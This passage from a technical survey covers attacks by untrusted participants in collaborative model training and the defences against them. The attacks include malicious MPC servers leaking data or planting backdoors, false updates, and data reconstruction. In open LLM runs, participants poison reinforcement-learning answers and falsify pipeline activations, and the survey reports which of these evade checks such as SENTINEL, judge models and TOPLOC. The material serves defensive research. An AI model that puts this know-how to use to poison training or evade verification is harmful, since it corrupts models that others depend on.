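Altered calculations can also make the finished model reveal more about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, which for a hospital model could show that a person was a patient there. Mislabelled training records are easier to identify because the model has to learn them as exceptions. The malicious server can use scaling to make the model treat a correctly labelled record as mislabelled. The table shows the percentage of training records an attacker could identify while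 mistaking only 0.1 per cent of other records for training records.

| Data | Model | Honest training | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| Hospital records | Logistic regression | 3.0 | 76.0 |
| Shopping records | Logistic regression | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Clothing | Neural network | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Hospital records | Neural network | 0.8 | 46.6 |
| Shopping records | Neural network | 0.4 | 6.0 |

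Extreme scaling in the last training step can make one record overwrite most of the model. Jagielski and colleagues recovered pictures of clothing this way, with an average error of 1.7 per cent of the brightness range for logistic regression and 3.6 per cent for neural networks. A server can also work with someone who supplies false records. On the hospital data, a few mislabelled records made a logistic regression model misclassify the attacker's chosen examples 8 per cent of the time, and adding scaling raised this to 100 per cent.

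### Reputation without detection

Jagielski and colleagues say the risk of detection is essentially zero. A passively secure protocol doesn't check the servers' work, so the other parties can only test the finished model. A backdoored model does nearly as well on ordinary tests as one trained honestly.

The claim is weaker for some of the other attacks. Recovering whole pictures reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. Jagielski and colleagues themselves don't consider this attack stealthy, or the one that made a model worse for one participant's population. In a test with data from five American states, the second attack lowered a neural network's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for California and by 2.7 for the others. Membership inference lowered the accuracy of the network trained on shopping records by 8 points on average. However, poor data or settings could also produce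 a bad model, and low accuracy doesn't show which server is to blame.

This undermines the argument from reputation. A covert participant that keeps its gains even when caught benefits from cheating unless its expected loss from exposure is larger. If there is no chance of detection, any gain makes cheating worthwhile, however much the company values its reputation. But a company that would lose 1,000 times its potential gain if exposed is deterred by any chance of detection above 0.1 per cent. Reputation can therefore be a strong deterrent if the protocol includes at least some checks.

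All the experiments used small models in a simulator that applied the errors to unencrypted calculations. The simulator used ordinary decimal arithmetic instead of the rounded whole numbers of real MPC, but Jagielski and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the two give similar results. The attacks are less certain to work as well on large models, since the attacker has to change the weights without seeing them.

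### The cost of checking the calculation

Actively secure training would prevent all these attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two general-purpose two-party protocols, one passively and one actively secure, for verifying how well a small trained network withstands changes to its inputs. Active security increased the time from 183 to 586 seconds and the data exchanged from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The increase might be similar for training, which uses many of the same operations, but the comparison doesn't cover training.

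Much of this time comes from the general-purpose software. The paper's own specialised program, which is only passively secure, did the same task in 4.3 seconds with 113 megabytes of communication. A specialised actively secure program might therefore take much less than 586 seconds, but nobody has built one for this task.

Active security adds less overhead if most servers are honest. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) studies fleets of vehicles that train a model together and use MPC only to combine their results. The passively secure protocols finished within about 30 seconds. A protocol secure against a malicious minority of servers had moderate overhead, and much of its extra work could be done in advance while the vehicles were parked. However, such protection can fail completely if too many servers collude, according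 to *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026).

Jagielski and colleagues also suggest using active security only for the function that produces a model's final output, which takes less than 1 per cent of the computing time in one existing system. This would stop the scaling attacks on membership and fairness, but the server could still shift gradients in the rest of the calculation.

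To catch shifting, the parties might check a random fraction $\alpha$ of all multiplications. A server that falsifies $p$ of them escapes with probability

$$(1-\alpha)^p$$

The shifting attack on the clothing data altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking one in every 50,000 multiplications would almost certainly expose it. But Jagielski and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of errors and think far fewer might be enough. With 15,000 errors, the same checks would catch the server only about 26 per cent of the time. Even that risk could deter a company with a lot to lose, but nobody yet knows how to build an efficient protocol that does this without revealing in advance which multiplications it will check.

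### False updates under secure aggregation

Active security doesn't help against a hospital that enters false data and then follows the protocol. The same problem arises in federated learning with secure aggregation, which shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates.

One common method hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out when the updates are added, as *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose two hospitals have the updates 0.92 and 0.94 and agree on the secret number 37.10. The first adds it and sends 38.02, and the second subtracts it and sends −36.16. The coordinator can't work out either update from these numbers, but they add up to 1.86, the sum of the two updates. With ten hospitals, every pair agrees on its own secret number.

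If one hospital then replaces its 1.00 with −9, the coordinator sees only that the total has become 0. Secure aggregation hides every hospital's update, including the malicious one, so the coordinator can't take a median or discard an outlier. It also can't tell whether one hospital lied or ten honest updates happened to cancel out.

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining updates in groups of three. The coordinator sees only each group's total and tests whether it makes the model worse. The groups change every round, and the coordinator expels clients whose groups fail this test too often. In the team's own tests, the method found over 95 per cent of malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of honest ones.

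These results assume that malicious clients attack in every round. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, an honest client has at least one of them as a partner in about 19 per cent of rounds. A client that always attacks is in a bad group every round and stands out clearly. If it attacks in only a fifth of rounds while the others always attack, it is in a bad group in about 35 per cent of rounds, and more rounds are needed to distinguish it from an unlucky honest client. The method also needs a good test set and a coordinator that follows the protocol.

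### Proofs of an update's size

A client can instead commit to its hidden update and give a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length, or norm, is below an agreed bound. This enforces the same limit as norm clipping without revealing the update to the coordinator.

A client proves that the sum of the squares of its weights is small, but the proof uses remainders after division by a fixed number, so a very large weight can appear to have a small square. For example, the square of 45 is 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101, so a weight of 45 could pass as one of about 2.2. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients therefore also prove that every weight lies in a range small enough that the sums don't wrap around. The system also scales all updates to the same length and uses a special kind of signature that keeps clients anonymous but stops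 any of them from submitting several updates in one round.

Even a perfect proof leaves a cheat some influence. Suppose the bound is 1 and there are 100 participants with equal weight. The most a cheat can do is to replace an honest update of length 1 with one of the same length in the opposite direction, which changes the average by

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{100} = 0.02$$

If a cheating participant moves the average by 0.02 each round in the same direction, the shift adds up to 1.00 after 50 rounds, unless honest training undoes some of it. With ten participants, the cheat can move the average by 0.2 each round and reach the same total in five rounds.

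A cheat can also concentrate its influence on a single weight. In a model with a million weights, an honest update of length 1 might change each weight by only 0.001. A cheat that puts the whole length into one weight can move that weight's average by 0.01, ten times as much as honest training would. A separate limit on each weight prevents this. Neither limit stops the small coordinated shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*, which are no larger than the differences between honest updates.

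The first systems for such proofs required a lot of communication and computation. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sent 75 megabytes for a model with 262,000 weights, 72 times as much as without encryption and proofs. Proofs that enforced a limit on each weight instead took 51 megabytes. The coordinator needed 19 to 20 seconds to process each client, or about half an hour for 100 clients one after another. If communication grew in proportion to model size, each client would have to send about 290 gigabytes per round for a model with a billion weights.

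In some existing systems, clients divide their updates between two servers as secret shares. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) introduced an exact check on the norm of these updates. For large updates, the check added only a few per cent to communication, while earlier methods had multiplied it by 16 to 32. PINE still requires two servers that don't collude, which may suit a group of hospitals better than a single company that runs its own training.

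*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) uses one server. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and sends shares of that key to a committee of other clients. The committee adds up its shares and reveals only the sum of the keys, which decrypts the sum of the updates because the encryption is additive. Since the keys are much shorter than the updates, this takes much less communication than sharing the updates. Each client also proves that it encrypted its update correctly, shared the right key and kept its update within the norm bound.

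In Armadillo, the server leaves out any client whose proof fails and continues. In *RoFL*, the server has to abandon the round once it finds a malicious client, so anyone willing to be caught can block the training. The earlier system ACORN-robust can also continue, but it needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients, while Armadillo always needs three. In each exchange, the server has to wait for slow phones. Ma and colleagues report that Armadillo is up to 8.9 times as fast overall, although each client does about 1.6 times as much computation.

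They tested with settings for at most 5 per cent malicious clients and 5 per cent dropouts. Their privacy proof also assumes that the server follows the protocol, though it may collude with malicious clients. They argue that some earlier systems were presented as private against a malicious server without proof that this privacy still held once clients had to prove facts about their updates. A participant that distrusts the coordinator should therefore not assume that a system with norm proofs also protects it from a cheating coordinator.

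### Robust rules on hidden updates

To catch false updates of normal size, several servers can run a robust aggregation rule under MPC. They split each update into secret shares and compute the distances and comparisons without seeing the values. This takes much more computation than adding the updates. With 100 clients and a million weights, a rule like Krum needs the distances between 4,950 pairs of updates, or about five billion multiplications every round.

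*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses MPC to group similar updates, then sends each group of clients a model made only from that group's updates. If the grouping is correct, even a malicious majority can't distort the honest clients' model. For ResNet-18, an image network, a round took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning. The extra time seems acceptable for hospitals, though not necessarily for phones. A children's hospital whose updates differ from all the others might end up in a group of its own and gain nothing from the federation.

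Newer systems reduce computation and communication by comparing compressed updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) presents a system that runs a check like FLTrust's on encrypted updates. It compresses the updates only for this check, so the model still learns from the full versions. Without compression, the system needed over 500 times less computation and 6 times less communication than ShieldFL, an earlier system. Compression reduced computation by a further factor of 25 to 35 and communication by a further factor of 17. The defence still worked when compression left only one number for every 10,000 weights.

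However, compression can hide an attack. If it adds neighbouring weights together, for example, an honest update of (1, 1) and a false one of (5, −3) both become 2. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), which also uses compression, warns that compression errors can make a malicious update look harmless. The servers could make this harder to exploit by choosing a random compression only after clients have committed to their updates.

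The servers that combine the updates may also cheat. *PRoVeFL* (2026) runs robust rules on encrypted updates and checks that the servers combined them correctly. The check works if at least one server is honest.

### Voting among separately trained models

When all training takes place under MPC, participants enter records instead of updates, so there are no individual updates to compare. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022), in *SafeNet*, showed that false records can easily distort such a model. With one dishonest owner among 20, they planted a backdoor that worked every time. In another attack, the model misclassified chosen examples more than 83 per cent of the time. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal either attack.

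In this defence, each owner trains a model on its own records and gives the servers shares of the finished model, along with some records for testing. The servers test all the models under MPC and exclude those with low accuracy. To classify a new scan, they run the remaining models, still under MPC, and take a majority vote. One dishonest owner can corrupt only its own model, and so only one vote.

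The number of dishonest owners this can tolerate depends on how often honest models are wrong. Suppose $t$ of $m$ owners are dishonest and always vote for the wrong answer, while each honest model errs with probability $p$. On average, the correct answer gets $(m-t)(1-p)$ votes. This has to be at least half of all votes, so

$$t \le \frac{m(1-2p)}{2(1-p)}$$

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate eight dishonest ones if honest models are wrong 10 per cent of the time, but only five if they are wrong 30 per cent of the time. These figures assume that honest models make independent errors. If the same scans are difficult for every hospital's model, the models will tend to be wrong together, and it will take fewer dishonest owners to swing the vote.

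The servers can also calculate how many dishonest owners it would take to change a particular answer. If 14 models predict "pneumonia" and six predict "healthy", three dishonest owners can't have changed the result, because switching three votes would still leave "pneumonia" ahead by 11 to nine.

For one neural network, Chaudhari and colleagues reported 39 times faster training and 36 times less communication than with a four-server MPC system. Most of the improvement comes from training the models outside MPC. Each prediction is slower because the servers run up to 20 models instead of one. If the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layers, the servers can run the shared layers once.

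Voting loses some of the benefit of combining data. On small colour photographs, individual models averaged 54.0 per cent accuracy and the vote reached 62.8 per cent, close to the 65 per cent of a model trained on everyone's data. But if each hospital has only two or three cases of a rare disease, the separate models may all fail to recognise it, and then a vote won't help. Recognising such diseases may be why the hospitals wanted to train together. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest testing the vote first, since this takes little computation, and using ordinary MPC training if the vote isn't accurate enough.

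### Poisoning that reveals other participants' data

Distorting a model can also help a participant spy on others. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a single client that poisons the shared model to reconstruct other clients' training data. The client subtracts one round's shared model from the next to find the combined update, then searches for artificial pictures that would have produced a similar update. Updates reveal more about the data when the model is poorly trained, so the client sends false updates that slow down the training.

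In tests with ten clients, the attacker reconstructed handwritten digits and pictures of clothing more accurately when it poisoned the model than when it only listened. Reversing its own update was the most effective method overall, but this lowered the model's accuracy on digits from 81.4 to 48.1 per cent, which a coordinator would probably notice. Planting a backdoor lowered accuracy less, to 57.3 per cent, but also helped the attacker less. In one comparison after ten rounds, it reduced the reconstruction error by only 1 to 11 per cent, depending on the data and the model's starting weights.

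Some defences made the leak worse. All four robust rules that Yue and colleagues tested made reconstruction easier when the attacker only listened. The researchers suggest this happened because robust rules can slow down honest training and often leave out some of the updates, so each remaining update is less well hidden in the average. Overall, a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed pictures by 10 to 15 per cent compared with no defence. But the effect depended on the attack. When the attacker reversed its updates, the median made reconstruction harder on the clothing data.

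Clients can also add random noise to their updates to protect their data. In the first 20 rounds, more noise sometimes made reconstruction easier, apparently because it kept the model from learning. In later rounds, more noise tended to protect the data better. When the attacker poisoned the model, combining noise with Krum made the pictures easier to reconstruct than using no defence. These results come from small pictures and ten clients, and Yue and colleagues expect reconstruction to get harder with more clients.

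Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only needs the shared model that every client receives. Running a robust rule under MPC doesn't prevent it either, and Krum would be an especially poor choice. In the example round, Krum adopts one hospital's update of 0.98. The servers never see whose update that is, but all ten hospitals can get that hospital's exact update for every weight by subtracting the old model from the new one.

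Participants who train entirely under MPC can avoid this by keeping the weights hidden until training ends. They then need active security, because under a passively secure protocol a malicious server can still make the finished model reveal more about its training data.

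## Untrusted participants in language-model training over the internet

Some organisations train language models on machines that belong to strangers. Anyone with suitable hardware can join these open training runs, often for payment, and leave without notice. Other participants may know them only by an account number, so the threat of losing a deposit or future pay has to deter misconduct in place of contracts and reputation.

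In open runs, unlike in a federation of hospitals, the training data are usually public, so the organisers can test or repeat a participant's work. The difficulty is doing this with much less computation than the work itself required.

A participant can falsify different things depending on its job. If it holds the whole model, it can falsify the full updates it computes. If it holds one stage of layers, it can falsify the values that pass through it, and if it writes sample answers from which the model later learns, it can falsify those answers.

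### Full updates: Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. They call its training the largest collaborative run of its kind to date. Earlier large runs over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only approved participants. The Covenant-72B run was open to anyone who registered through Bittensor, a blockchain on which people offer computing power for AI tasks. However, the organisers expected each participant to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre graphics processors.

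In each round, a participant trained for 30 steps on its assigned text, which took 20 minutes. It then divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, kept only the 64 largest changes in each block and rounded them to two bits. It saved most of the rest for later rounds. The compressed update was more than 146 times smaller, so exchanging updates took only about 70 seconds.

A validator decided whose updates counted, using a scoring system called Gauntlet. The validator applies an update to the model and measures how much the model's error falls on a small sample of text. Testing every participant in every round would take too much computation, so the validator tests some at a time and keeps a running ranking, similar to player ratings in online games. It also runs quick checks on all participants, such as whether they are working from the current version of the model. *Incentivizing Permissionless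 Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which introduced Gauntlet, reports an earlier open run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights and paid participants tokens in proportion to how useful their updates were.

Paying participants for updates gives them a reason to copy. A participant could train once and submit the result under five names, or download somebody else's update and submit that. Gauntlet therefore compares how much an update lowers the model's error on the text assigned to its sender with how much it lowers the error on other text. Suppose an honest update lowers the error by 0.010 on its sender's text and by 0.006 on other text. If a participant with a different assignment copies it, the update will lower the error by about 0.006 on both the copier's assigned text and other text. The copier gets a negative score whenever the update happens to do better on the other text.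 This would happen in only about half of the comparisons, so the ranking needs many rounds to expose the copier. A participant who mixes a little real training into a copied update might avoid detection for longer.

The run also scaled each update by the median length of all updates, so that no participant could dominate the average with a very large one. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round, and 16.9 of these updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues write that Gauntlet filtered out submissions that looked poor or dishonest, including suspected copies. However, the run accepted at most 20 updates per round, so the 7.5 left out on average included some honest ones from rounds with more active participants.

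At least 70 different identifiers contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues treat this as a minimum number of participants, because an identifier can change owners. But one owner could hold several identifiers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent parties.

The finished model did about as well as two older models of similar size trained in data centres. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers knowledge of many subjects, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on each.

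| Model | Where it trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to all | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| Psyche Consilience, 40 billion weights | Internet, approved participants | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion weights | Internet, approved participants | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion weights | Data centre | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
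| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | Data centre | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

These models differ in training data and methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of open participation. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI.

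The scores show that cheating, if there was any, did not ruin the model, but they can't rule out a backdoor. Gauntlet rewards updates that make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so a participant that trains properly on its assigned text and adds some poisoned documents could still earn a good score. With about 17 updates in each average, that participant would supply about 6 per cent of the average in every round it joined, so the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor may differ from the 250 that were enough in centralised training.

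### Stages of layers: false values in the pipeline

A participant with a smaller machine can hold one stage of layers, as in Unextractable Protocol Models. During training, intermediate values called activations pass from stage to stage until the last stage measures the error. Gradients, which show how each stage's output should change, then travel back through the stages. A malicious participant can alter the activations or gradients it sends.

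Robust averaging does not protect against tampered activations. It compares several updates to the same weights, but each activation goes directly to the next stage without being averaged. Several participants may hold copies of the same stage, but each processes different text, so their outputs should differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

A false value also makes honest participants look guilty. Suppose four participants in sequence each double the number they receive, so that 1 becomes 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the second sends −4 instead of 4, the third correctly doubles it to −8 and the fourth to −16. The last three outputs all differ from the expected values, although only the second participant cheated.

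Repeating every calculation on a second machine would expose cheating but use up half of the available computing power. Random audits may come too late, because some attacks damage the model within a few steps. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts trusted verifiers between the stages. All activations and gradients pass through these verifiers, which need so little computation that they can run without graphics processors.

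Each verifier keeps a running average of what it has seen. If $\bar h_t$ is the mean of the activations that all copies of a stage send at step $t$, the running average is

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

with $\beta = 0.9$ for activations and 0.8 for gradients. The verifier compares every new set of values with this average in four ways. It measures the average difference, the squared distance after putting both on the same scale, the share of values with the opposite sign, and the difference between the overall distributions of values.

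The threshold for a suspicious difference depends on recent honest behaviour. The verifier finds the median and quartiles of the differences from the past 100 steps. If the median is 1.0 and the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, the usual statistical rule allows differences within 0.3 of the median, which is 1.5 times the gap between the quartiles. A participant at 1.35 would therefore fail. SENTINEL then adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1 per cent.

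A participant that exceeds the limit a hundredfold is removed immediately. Smaller violations earn one strike each, and five strikes lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel a strike. A participant could therefore misbehave about once every hundred steps without being banned, though this would probably do little harm. When a verifier flags a participant, it alerts the verifiers further along so that they don't flag honest participants for passing on the damage.

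### What SENTINEL caught and missed

In the main tests, 128 participants trained a language model with 600 million weights for 5,000 steps. The model had 16 stages, with eight participants on each. Two of every eight were malicious, and only a quarter of these attacked at the same time. Without an attack, the final loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was 3.82. The table shows seven of the attacks. The "small noise" attack adapts the method of *A Little Is Enough* to stay within the normal spread of values.

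| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with small noise | 100% | 3.83 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with small noise | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
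| Gradients with 10% of signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL missed all the attackers that reversed the signs of gradients, perhaps because honest gradients often change sign from one batch of text to the next. Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that the attacks it missed did far less damage than most it caught. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below the limit can't stop training from settling near a point where honest training could have settled. The maximum distance from that point grows in proportion to the limit.

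The damage from missed attacks is still noticeable. A loss of 3.98 instead of 3.82 means a perplexity about 17 per cent higher, and the organisers would have to pay for more training to make up for it. These attacks aimed only to disrupt training. An attacker planting a backdoor would try to keep the loss low, so a small effect on loss is not evidence that a missed attack was harmless.

In a harder test, three of every eight participants on each stage were malicious. They all started at the same time and used a random mixture of attacks. On three collections of text, SENTINEL caught 87 to 92 per cent of the malicious participants, and the loss stayed within about 0.01 of its value without an attack. But 8 to 18 per cent of the participants it banned were honest.

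Larger runs gave less consistent results. In a run with a model of 1.2 billion weights, SENTINEL caught every participant that sent old activations, but five out of every eight participants it flagged were honest. It caught none of those that added random noise to their activations. A run with four billion weights and 176 participants ended at a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack, although SENTINEL caught only 69 per cent of the attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not tune the system much for the larger runs, so better settings might reduce the errors.

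SENTINEL was also tested against attackers who knew how it works. These attackers kept a running average like the verifier's and sent values that drifted away from it in a fixed direction. SENTINEL caught all of them, while the same attack without SENTINEL raised the loss to about 7.78. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one way of using that knowledge. In another test, false alarms increased when more than 60 per cent of the malicious participants coordinated their attacks.

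All these results depend on favourable conditions. The verifiers and the participants that hold the first and last stages are honest. Only honest participants take part in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers learn what normal values look like. Fewer than half of the participants on each stage are malicious.

An honest majority on every stage is harder to achieve than the overall malicious share of 25 per cent suggests. Suppose 32 of 128 participants are malicious and the organisers randomly assign eight participants to each of 16 stages. The chance that at least one stage has four or more malicious participants is over 80 per cent. The experiments avoided this by placing the same number of malicious participants on each stage. More participants per stage would also solve the problem. With 100 on each of 16 stages, the condition derived by Dolatabadi and colleagues allows 492 of the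 1,600 participants, or about 31 per cent, to be malicious while keeping an honest majority on every stage with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a participant's contribution can be ordinary text. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The answers take a lot of computing power to generate but very little bandwidth to send, so the work suits machines scattered across the internet.

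A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same question with each other. An answer typically gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its format and final result are correct, and 0 otherwise. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If four of 12 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.41 and each wrong one about −0.71. Training applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, including words unrelated to solving the problem.

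*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) demonstrates an attack on training in which participants share their answers, score them and then each update their own copy of the model. A malicious participant submits answers with correct results but unwanted content in the reasoning. These answers earn the full reward, so the honest participants' models learn the unwanted content together with the solution.

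In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion weights, and each iteration used 32 questions with 12 answers each. The attacks reached success rates of up to 100 per cent in as few as 50 iterations. The table shows the effect on the honest participants' models and how well two defences worked.

| Attack | Effect without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
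|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the phrase "Hail to the Thief" | In almost all answers after about 40 iterations | Stops it | Stops it |
| Teach that 2 and 2 make 5 | Succeeds about 90% of the time | Misses it | Stops it only after about 50 iterations |
| Load a code library that the attacker might control | Succeeds over 50% of the time | Stops it | Stops it |
| Make answers needlessly long | More than doubles their length | Misses it | Misses it |

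The attacker's influence also depends on who chooses the questions. If everyone answers the same questions, a malicious participant supplies only some of the answers in each group, and the attack fails when its share is very small. If participants choose their own questions, a malicious participant controls every answer in its groups. The arithmetic attack then remained almost as effective with a smaller malicious share. Keeping the correct results secret did not help, because an attacker can have the model solve a question several times and use the most common result.

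The probability check works only if all participants have the same model. Each recipient runs the answer through its own copy and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. An irrelevant phrase fails this test, but the wrong answer "5" after "2 + 2 =" passes because the model does not assign it a very low probability.

The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and sets the answer's reward to zero if it finds something wrong or malicious. Blagoev and colleagues used a judge with 14 billion weights and had it reason before deciding. It accepted fewer than 4 per cent of poisoned answers from the phrase and arithmetic attacks, but rejected about a quarter of good ones. A judge with 32 billion weights accepted 96 per cent of good answers but missed 37 per cent of poisoned answers with the inserted phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers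 who write their answers to mislead the judge.

Neither defence stops the overlong answers. The attacker asks the trained model the same question many times and submits the longest correct answer, so every token comes from the model and the reasoning is sound. The honest participants' models gradually learn to write more than they need to, which makes them slower and more expensive to use. Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting length for each kind of task, but some hard problems need long answers.

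### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) let anyone take part in training a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Strangers' machines only generated the answers used for training, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself. Trusted validators checked the answers before a trusted group of machines used them to compute the updates.

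A paid participant in such a run could save money by answering with a smaller model. To catch this, INTELLECT-2 uses TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) developed at Prime Intellect, the company behind both projects. While the model writes, the participant records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint, about a thousandth of the size of the layer's full output.

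The validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the values. This is up to 100 times as fast as generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once but has to generate them one at a time. TOPLOC uses only the largest values, which are the least sensitive to rounding, so it can tolerate small rounding differences between processors, unlike refereed delegation, which needs results that match bit for bit.

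The main test compares the rough size of each value, which a computer stores as a power of two. The validator rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 powers differ from those it computes itself. In the experiments, honest answers produced at most 28 such differences, even when the participant and the validator used different processors or software. Secretly adding instructions to the question produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

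Ong and colleagues found no false accusations and no missed cheats in these tests. The wide gap between honest and dishonest results makes this more convincing, but a large run needs a very low error rate. Each step of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 answers. If validators checked all of them and wrongly rejected one in 10,000, some honest participant would fail every two or three steps. A participant that failed was fined and lost its place in the run.

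Creating the fingerprints slowed the participants by about 1 per cent. The validators checked a random sample of the submitted answers, typically in less than a minute.

However, a fingerprint only shows that the correct model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A participant can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it once to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. They also expect it to have trouble detecting small changes to the instructions or slight retraining of the model, and they found only a narrow margin between ordinary calculations and ones with 8-bit numbers.

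Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added further checks. They examined the probability that the large model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains more tokens that the large one rates as unlikely. Participants might also cut answers short to save computation, so each answer had to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave the end marker a probability above 10 per cent. A formula based on each participant's address and the current step determined which questions they had to answer, so they couldn't pick easy ones.

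These checks don't show why a participant submitted an answer. Somebody who runs the right model many times on the assigned question and submits the longest correct answer would pass the fingerprint test and probably the other checks. False arithmetic might also pass if the model assigns each token a plausible probability. TOPLOC also does not check whether the questions are sound or whether somebody poisoned the original model's training data.

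One feature of INTELLECT-2 might limit overlong answers, although its designers added it for another reason. They wanted users to be able to choose how long the model thinks, so they gave each question a target length $l_{\text{target}}$ and reduced the reward for an answer of length $l$ to

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003\,\lvert l_{\text{target}} - l \rvert$$

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long gets a reward of 0.7 instead of 1, so it has a lower advantage than correct answers of the right length. An attacker could still submit answers that are only slightly too long.

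Blagoev and colleagues propose a stricter check for models that all participants share. If the organisers fix the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, and all machines round in the same way, anyone can confirm that an answer is exactly what the model should have produced. This would probably also stop overlong answers, because a participant could no longer choose among many attempts. The check would require the kind of reproducible arithmetic that Arun and colleagues developed for refereed delegation.

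### Whether distrust limits the size of open runs

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists trust among the main difficulties of open training but concludes that it won't ultimately prevent large runs. The article states this as its author's belief and gives little evidence for it. A footnote explains that good engineering can cope with mixed and unreliable hardware, but that is a different problem from participants who cheat.

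Epoch AI expects the supply of computing power to be the main limit on training over the internet. At the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models. Covenant-72B took about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight and token, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for earlier internet runs. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030, because it doubts that the projects can attract enough hardware.

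Epoch AI estimates from the size of volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network that today's training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. If Covenant-72B's limit of 20 participants per round grew by the same factor and their machines stayed the same, a round would have between 600 and 60,000 participants. The largest test of SENTINEL had 256. Checking more participants also takes more validators, whom the organisers would also have to trust.

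## Tampering with trusted execution environments

The organisers of an open training run rely on trusted validators because they can't see what happens on strangers' machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave, is meant to make such a machine trustworthy whoever owns it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate three roles: a cloud provider runs the chip, its manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. In joint training, these roles can overlap. For example, if ten hospitals train a model together and one of them owns the machine, that hospital runs the chip and also has an interest in the other hospitals' records and the finished model.

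### An attested training run, step by step

Suppose the ten hospitals pool their records in a TEE to train a model. They agree that the finished weights will stay there, but every hospital may send scans to the model and receive answers. A dishonest participant might want to steal the weights or the records, or secretly change what the model learns.

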